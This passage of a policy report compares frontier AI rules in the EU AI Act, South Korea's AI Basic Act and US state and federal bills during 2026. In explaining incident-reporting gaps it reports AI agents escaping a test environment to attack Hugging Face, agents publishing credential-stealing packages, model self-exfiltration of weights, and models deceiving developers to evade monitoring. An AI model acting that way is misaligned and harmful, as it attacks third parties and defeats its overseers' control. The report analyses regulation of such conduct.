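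Signing the code is voluntary. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed.

The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on checking whether they follow the code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, it must also take their commitments into account when setting a fine. However, the European Union's 2026 amendments state that the code creates no presumption of conformity, so a developer that follows every measure has good evidence that it obeys the Act, but the Commission or a court may still disagree.

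Putting the detail in a code makes it easier to update, because experts can revise a test procedure without asking Parliament to amend the Act. But where the code goes beyond the Act, a developer can refuse to follow it without necessarily breaking the law.

### The Commission's enforcement powers

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model developers on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. It can now demand information and access to a model for its own tests. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A withdrawal or recall does not require that finding and need only be necessary and appropriate.

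A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A recall would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer could switch it off, but it would do much less about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

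The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss risk assessments with the developer. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models.

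The Commission took a harder tone after AI agents broke into outside organisations that summer. On 11 September a spokesman said it could recall models in extreme cases, a possibility it had not previously raised in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

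Requests for information don't show whether the Commission would use its stronger powers against a company that resisted. The Commission also has few people to do the work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The 2026 amendments require adequate resources for the AI Office but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

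### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and what it left alone

The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise companies. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The final regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

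It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. In the triage example, if the small firm launched its tool before December 2027 and did not significantly change the design, the firm and the public hospital would have until August 2030 to comply.

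The regulation also reduced some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but they must take measures to support that understanding. An AI feature that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. Machinery makers will mainly follow machinery law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

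Some rules on use became stricter or stayed on schedule. Besides the ban on non-consensual intimate images, the regulation bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The transparency duties kept their August 2026 date, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, although generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

None of the relief applied to the main duties on frontier developers. The European Union's amendments left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on time. The amendments made only minor changes to the rules for models. For example, the Commission still assesses whether a code of practice is adequate but can no longer approve one through a formal legal act.

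The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can inspect offices, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

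### Why the definition of a serious incident fits models badly

The duty to report serious incidents depends on a definition that legislators wrote for AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI explains that they did not adapt this definition when they added rules for models. In the Act, a model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a working product that uses a model.

An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

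- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This works for the triage tool, because the hospital and the firm can recognise a serious incident if the tool ranks a patient too low and the patient dies. It works much less well when a model escapes from a test or a thief copies its weights. These events may not hurt anyone immediately, but both could lead to much greater harm later.

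In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. On a literal reading of the EU's rules for AI systems, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no serious breach of fundamental rights is publicly known. The remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, but "property" in those rules appears to mean physical objects.

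The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of the weights. In self-exfiltration, a model copies itself out of a secure environment, so a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice also calls for signatories to report serious breaches to which their models contributed. The Institute for Law & AI finds this reading persuasive because the reports exist to warn regulators about dangers that only the developer can see.

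But the guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but apparently did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. These cases show how much the regulator may depend on a company's choice to report, though they don't prove that OpenAI broke the law.

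It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company never sells. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, so a proper report would have to cover the internal model too. If the attack had involved only internal models, the duty to report it would have been much less certain.

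According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model with systemic risk counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, even if the company uses it only for internal processes. A model still being tested in California may not meet that description.

The AI Office could quickly clarify in its guidelines that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and perhaps near misses too. The Institute for Law & AI also suggests rewarding companies that report, as aviation authorities do by offering protection from sanctions to people who report safety problems. Both measures would help with cooperative companies, but a company determined to report as little as possible could still argue that the guidelines go beyond the Act.

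Legislators could settle the question by writing a separate definition for models. It could list events that a developer can observe, such as stolen weights or an autonomous cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. The Digital Omnibus changed other definitions in the same article of the Act but not this one. The EU signed the Omnibus on 8 July, too early for the Hugging Face attack to influence it, but the mismatch had been in the Act since 2024.

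### What South Korea's AI Basic Act promotes and requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed its Act in December 2024 with support from both main parties. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, says in its notice on the draft decree that the Act aims to develop the AI industry and to lay a foundation for safe, trustworthy AI.

The Act's promotional chapters support data, clusters of AI companies and the adoption of AI, according to *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a paper from ITIF, a US technology policy think tank. The government must also draw up regular national AI plans. ITIF approves of most of this but worries that the Act favours small and medium-sized companies, because it believes South Korea needs large ones to compete abroad.

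The Act regulates three areas: high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). High-impact AI corresponds roughly to the EU's high-risk uses. Companies that provide it must give a meaningful explanation of its results and the main criteria behind them (Cooley, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, 2026). They must also plan how to protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. They need only make an effort, however, to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

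The Act excludes users, whom the Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes as those who receive AI products or services. If a Korean hospital that bought the triage tool counted as a user, the duties would fall on the tool's supplier. The EU, by contrast, regulates both the tool's supplier and a hospital that uses it.

### South Korea's duty for high-performance models

Article 32 of the Act sets out the safety duty for frontier systems, and an enforcement decree sets the threshold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists three criteria: training compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Companies with such systems may have to identify, assess and reduce risks and maintain a system for managing them. The law firm Baker Botts reports that a draft notice under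 the decree would require companies to apply these measures throughout the system's life and submit the results.

It is hard to say which models the duty covers, because there appears to be no official list and developers often do not publish how much compute they used. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model had reached the compute threshold, but that the government expected some to soon. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and some probably exceed it now.

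The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under two sets of duties. If a frontier developer sold an AI medical adviser directly to Korean patients, it might have to manage the model's wider risks under Article 32 and also meet the rules for high-impact AI. The overlap is justified because the duties address different dangers, but the company could reasonably use one set of test results for both.

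The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for five months when South Korea's frontier duty took effect, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. Korean officials' claim that their duty was a world first is therefore doubtful.

The Act also applies to foreign companies. A company without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, earned at least 10 billion won from AI services, or averaged a million daily users in South Korea. The representative gives the ministry a local contact, which matters because most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

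South Korea's penalties are very small compared with the EU's. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000, per violation. That is a negligible amount for a frontier developer. The ministry can also order a company to correct a problem or suspend a service, and obeying the order could cost far more than the fine.

For now the ministry is enforcing the Act lightly. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties before they began but promised flexibility. The International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The grace period gives small companies time to learn the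 rules, but it suits the frontier duty badly, because an investigation that begins only after a dangerous model has killed someone may come too late to prevent a disaster.

### Arguments for and against a single statute

A single statute can connect the company that makes a model with the firms that build on it. Suppose the triage tool ranks some patients too low because the underlying model misunderstands people who write in a second language. The small firm may notice the pattern but be unable to fix the model. Under the AI Act, its written agreement with the developer must provide the information and technical access it needs to comply, and it can alert the AI Office through the channel for such firms. Legislators could create the same links with two statutes, but they would have to keep the definitions and deadlines consistent through every amendment.

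Supporters also want one authority to supervise both layers. The European Union gave coherence and clarity as reasons for expanding the AI Office's role in 2026. An office that already knows a model's weaknesses can more quickly judge a product built on that model, and a company does not have to explain the same model to several regulators.

The EU has achieved this only in part, because one statute does not necessarily produce one regulator. If the frontier developer sold the triage tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the developer's compliance with its duties for the tool. When a small firm sells it, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. In both cases the hospital answers to a national authority, which is sensible because officials in Brussels are poorly placed to check whether nurses in a particular hospital understand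 the tool's rankings.

South Korea comes closer, since one ministry implements the whole Act. But that ministry also promotes the industry and describes its approach as "minimum regulation". It may be more reluctant than a separate safety regulator to suspend a model from a company that it hopes will become a national champion.

ITIF criticises the Korean Act for definitions so broad that they cover ordinary tools, and for requiring companies to report on their procedures instead of judging how well their systems perform. It also considers compute thresholds crude. Separate laws could have all these flaws too, but a combined statute makes broad definitions more tempting because its basic terms have to fit everything from a hiring program to a frontier model.

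The EU's incident-reporting gap is the clearest example of this problem, since a definition that suits products leaves out some of the worst things a model can do. A separate statute can have the same gap. California wrote SB 53 specifically for frontier models, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft causes death or injury. Legislators in both places defined an incident by harm that had already happened, but they should also have required reports of warning signs.

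Opponents of a single statute can also argue that a dispute over one part puts the rest at risk. When a legislature reopens a law to help small businesses, frontier developers can lobby for relief too. The Digital Omnibus is some evidence against this, because the EU delayed its high-risk rules by more than a year without weakening the main frontier duties. But it is only one case, and those duties were harder to postpone because they were already in force.

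On balance, a single statute is a reasonable choice if it gives models their own definitions and enforcement staff. The AI Act already has separate duties for models, so correcting its definition of a serious incident would not require a new law on frontier AI. Staffing may be harder to fix. The AI Office has taken on more products and platforms since July, and if its experts have to handle complaints about these, they will have less time to test frontier models.

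## Frontier rules and deregulation in the United States

The United States has no national AI statute like those of the EU and South Korea. States wrote the country's first binding rules for frontier developers, and President Trump's administration has tried to stop them from writing more. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force two of the most capable models off the market. Congress had passed no law on frontier safety by early December, but its members had drafted several bills that would let the government block a dangerous model under rules set in advance.

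### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in spring 2026, and it had become law by August. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

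The Illinois law uses the same compute threshold as the other two, 10^26 FLOP. All three put most of their duties, including the safety framework, on companies with annual revenue above about $500 million. Developers must also publish information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes several differences.

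| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent audit of large developers | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Filing on who owns the company | Not required | Required | Required |

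A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the laws depend mainly on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid a public lawsuit. The Illinois audit is therefore important, because without one a state may not find out that a company has ignored its own framework until an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. California and Illinois require developers to give employees an anonymous way to report problems.

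Like the EU's rules, the laws generally require an incident report only after someone has been harmed, though they also require one when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

None of the three laws sets a limit on how much risk a developer may take. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that copied existing industry practice became law. The state laws therefore changed companies' practices less than the consequences of abandoning them. A company that could once quietly drop its safety framework now risks a lawsuit.

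### The orders of December 2025 and June 2026

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also put at risk some of the federal broadband money due to states with such laws. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. Only Congress or a court could displace SB 53, which took effect three weeks later as planned.

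According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House then asked Congress, in a framework of March 2026, to bar states from regulating AI development on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, as well as control over where companies build data centres and over their own use of AI.

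The argument has some force, because a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a rule made in California affects users in Texas who had no vote on it. But the frontier laws now in force are a weak example of a costly patchwork. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours can meet the usual deadline in all three states, and it can reuse much of the safety framework it writes for one state in the others. Rules on how AI is used vary more and affect far more companies, yet the White House framework would leave many of those rules in place.

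In June 2026, another executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the framework's purpose as assessing risks to national security and cybersecurity. Early access could, for example, give agencies time to repair flaws in their own networks that a new model might help attackers find. The order stated that it did not create a licence. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

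### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Congress designed the controls to keep these from foreign rivals, not to test whether a product is safe to sell at home.

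Export controls can affect domestic customers. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country can count as an export. An online service with millions of users may have no quick way to check everyone's nationality, so the surest way to keep foreign citizens out may be to close the service to everyone.

Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

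Business customers who had built products on the withdrawn models had to switch to another model or wait. Suppose the small firm in the triage example had used one of them. Connecting the tool to an older model might take an afternoon, but the replacement could rank patients differently. The firm would have to repeat its safety tests, and the hospital would have to rank patients by hand until nurses could rely on the tool again. Firms can reduce this risk by keeping a second model tested and ready, though small ones may struggle to pay for it.

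An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government has in effect created a licensing system. The June order was voluntary, but once one developer has lost its best models, its competitors have good reason to seek the government's agreement before releasing theirs, so the arrangement differs little from licensing in practice.

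The public knows little about how officials judge a model under the voluntary framework, and US law exempts export-control decisions from the usual route for challenging agencies in court. Under an ordinary licensing law, the criteria would at least be public and a company could appeal. Supporters of light regulation have as much reason to object as supporters of strict safety rules, because companies can't plan around a standard they have never seen and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had displeased them.

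The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) similarly thought that what it called the "Fable incident", after Anthropic's Fable model, showed a need to address the national security risks of advanced AI in a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate way.

### The September accord

The government also continued to rely on voluntary commitments from companies. An accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalties for a company that breaks them. Two weeks earlier, safety and consumer groups had warned the Senate about this kind of arrangement in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups welcomed recent transparency commitments but said that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

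*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's "SI Force", the AI task force Trump had announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. After the June withdrawal, developers may find such a request hard to refuse, even if no statute backs it. The arrangement is therefore stronger than an ordinary promise, but its strength depends on what the current administration wants, and a later president could drop the request without asking Congress.

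### The Great American AI Act

Congress had already rejected one attempt to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried a narrower approach. Their draft of the Great American AI Act, published on 4 June 2026, would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would have left in place laws on using or deploying AI, laws that apply to everyone, and people's existing rights to sue.

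In exchange, large frontier developers would have had federal duties much like those in the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office puts the threshold for these developers at $500 million in revenue. Besides publishing a safety framework, each would have had to hire a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The auditor would have checked whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. Of the state laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit, and it has no licensing system for auditors.

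The draft also included measures to promote AI. It would have given small companies and researchers access to computing power and data, opened more federal datasets for training AI, and paid for AI courses in schools and community colleges. CAISI would have received up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The draft would also have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

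The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could have displaced all three state frontier laws. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted Congress to displace fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

That criticism was fair, because the draft would have taken more power from the states than it gave the federal government. CAISI's own standards would have been voluntary. The draft's summary describes fines of up to $1 million a day and court injunctions against companies that broke the rules, but no power to stop a model just because it was dangerous. The three-year limit was a sensible safeguard, since it would have let states regulate development again if the federal system had worked badly. But three years is a long time in this field, and states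 could not have corrected mistakes in the meantime.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with other members of both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted to focus on the largest developers and avoid a patchwork of state rules.

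The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly audit |
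| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess safety continuously |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary, welcomes the spending test because it should catch laboratories that spend heavily but earn little. It would catch only some of them, because the bill requires a company to meet both tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion building a powerful model but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit, even if it used the model to automate its own research.

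The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a new method let companies build dangerous models with half the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust the EU's compute threshold itself.

The definition of an incident is better than those in the state laws and the EU's AI Act. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It would also have to report a model that deceived it to evade monitoring, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The June draft had allowed 15 days for most reports and left out deception.

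### How a verifier would judge safety

The licensed verifier would assess whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

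This standard is much more permissive than Russell's. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $20 billion. It would pass at any probability of disaster below 10%. The comparison also leaves out cheap precautions that the developer has neglected. If spending $10 million would halve the risk, the developer could refuse and the model would still pass, although the Under Secretary could require more through rules on safety frameworks.

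A verifier would report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The bill would fine a developer that hid documents or misled the government in its response. The bill's verification section sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, but the Under Secretary could make rules on when developers must make corrections.

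To stop verifiers from being lenient with the developers that pay them, the bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry and lets the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would risk assessing a frontier model without some protection, but this bill offers so much that the main risk for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

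### Emergency orders and state laws under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds a model already on sale can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and judges the danger imminent, would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require new findings. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office lists a maximum fine of $10 million per violation per day for disobeying, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

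The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The order would also have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted.

The Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, instead of withdrawing it from everyone. In the virus example, the government could close the public chatbot but let the triage firm keep using the model, as long as the firm's product could not pass on dangerous answers.

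The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. It might still use them for another reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army, so companies' protection would depend on courts looking closely at the government's reasons.

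The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause would cover laws already in force, but the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute it targets. As the summary words it, the clause would stop a state from requiring another safety report but might still let it ban very large training runs, because a ban doesn't fall into any of the three listed categories.

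### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

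The Commerce Secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care adapts well to new dangers because it does not list particular tests, but with the duty alone, a company often learns only after an accident whether a court thinks it did enough. Letting officials ask for evidence beforehand would make the duty more useful, because they could settle some of these disputes before anyone was hurt.

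In their letter of 16 September, the safety groups asked for more than this. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to test models, and states to remain free to go further than Congress.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release.

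Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* highlights the draft's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same threshold. Anthropic's draft is weaker mainly because evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the decision afterwards. If a model's weights were about to become public, waiting even a few days for a court order could make the order useless.

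Requiring a court's approval protects companies from political retaliation, a reasonable concern after the June withdrawal. Short provisional orders followed by a prompt hearing would offer much of the same protection with less delay.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with the framework Anthropic had published in June, under which the government could block or deter dangerous models. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough."

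### The bills of November and December

On 19 November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act that week.

Hashim and colleagues report that each of the three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would displace stronger state laws. Five months earlier, displacing such laws had been central to Obernolte and Trahan's plan. Jacobs now describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy similarly spoke of leaving room for Utah's own safeguards.

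The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for advanced models. Both rely on independent organisations to assess models.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models harmed other people through unintended actions, such as the OpenAI agents' attacks that summer.

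The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address the pace of development directly. CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Amodei had called for legislation on both points, but this bill would let a public body decide whether the limits were strict enough.

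| Proposal | Who checks the models | Government's power to stop a model | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Licensed private auditors | Court injunctions against violations | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Emergency orders | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports |
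| Senate talks, September | Not agreed | Power to block, with a right to go to court | Displaced |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators without a licence | Only after persuading a court | Some displaced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Independent verifiers | Power to block | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Power to block and emergency orders | Stronger laws survive |
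| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Stronger laws survive |

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029. Government evaluators need time to hire staff and develop tests, but Congress could apply the simpler duties, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights, much sooner.

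None of these bills had passed by 4 December 2026. Any that fail to pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, including the bill to ban superintelligence. Democrats will then control Congress and choose which bills its committees consider, but they will still need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a veto. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

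Leaving state laws in place could make a compromise harder. The main benefit of the earlier drafts for developers would have been a single set of national rules. Without it, they would have new federal duties on top of the state ones, and Republicans who want uniform rules would have less reason to vote for the bill.

### Training data, hiring software and the line between development and use

The June draft would have displaced state laws on developing models and kept those on using them, but many state laws contain elements of both. For example, California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contained copyrighted works or personal information.

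AB 2013 applies when a company offers its system to the public, which suggests that the law regulates deployment, but the company must disclose how it developed the model. Trahan's office expected the draft to displace AB 2013, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it did, California could try to obtain the same information by forbidding shops and websites to offer a chatbot without a label describing its training data, and argue that this was a rule about sales.

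The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have been clearer because it listed the subjects on which states could not add duties. AB 2013 concerns copyright and privacy more than catastrophes, so that version would probably not have preempted it.

A law on hiring software is easy to classify when it regulates the employer. Illinois's HB 3773 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants and requires them to tell applicants when they use AI. Because the law regulates the use of AI, neither the June draft nor the July bill would have displaced it.

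The answer is less certain if a state regulates the company that makes the software. Suppose a state required that company to test its product for racial bias before selling it. If the company had made the product by fine-tuning a frontier model, it might have to run the test during fine-tuning and retrain the model if the model failed. Under the June draft, the company could argue that the state was regulating the development of a model. The state would reply that it was regulating a product for choosing employees. The Future of Privacy Forum expected such disputes, noting that some state laws require systems that employers will use to undergo risk assessments before deployment.

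Such a company would probably have lost the argument under the July bill, because a test for racial bias has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Congress could therefore avoid many lawsuits by naming the duties it wants to take over instead of trying to separate development from use. Neither approach would give small software companies the same hiring rules in all 50 states, though uniform hiring rules would help most of them far more than uniform rules on frontier models they will never train.

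## Deployment policy and frontier oversight in China and the United Kingdom

China and the United Kingdom have no general AI statute. China promotes AI through government plans and puts binding duties mainly on services the public can use. The UK leaves oversight of AI uses to its existing regulators and tests frontier models only when developers agree. A company launching a chatbot therefore faces much stricter controls in China. But in early December 2026, neither country legally required frontier developers to check whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

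### China's AI Plus policy

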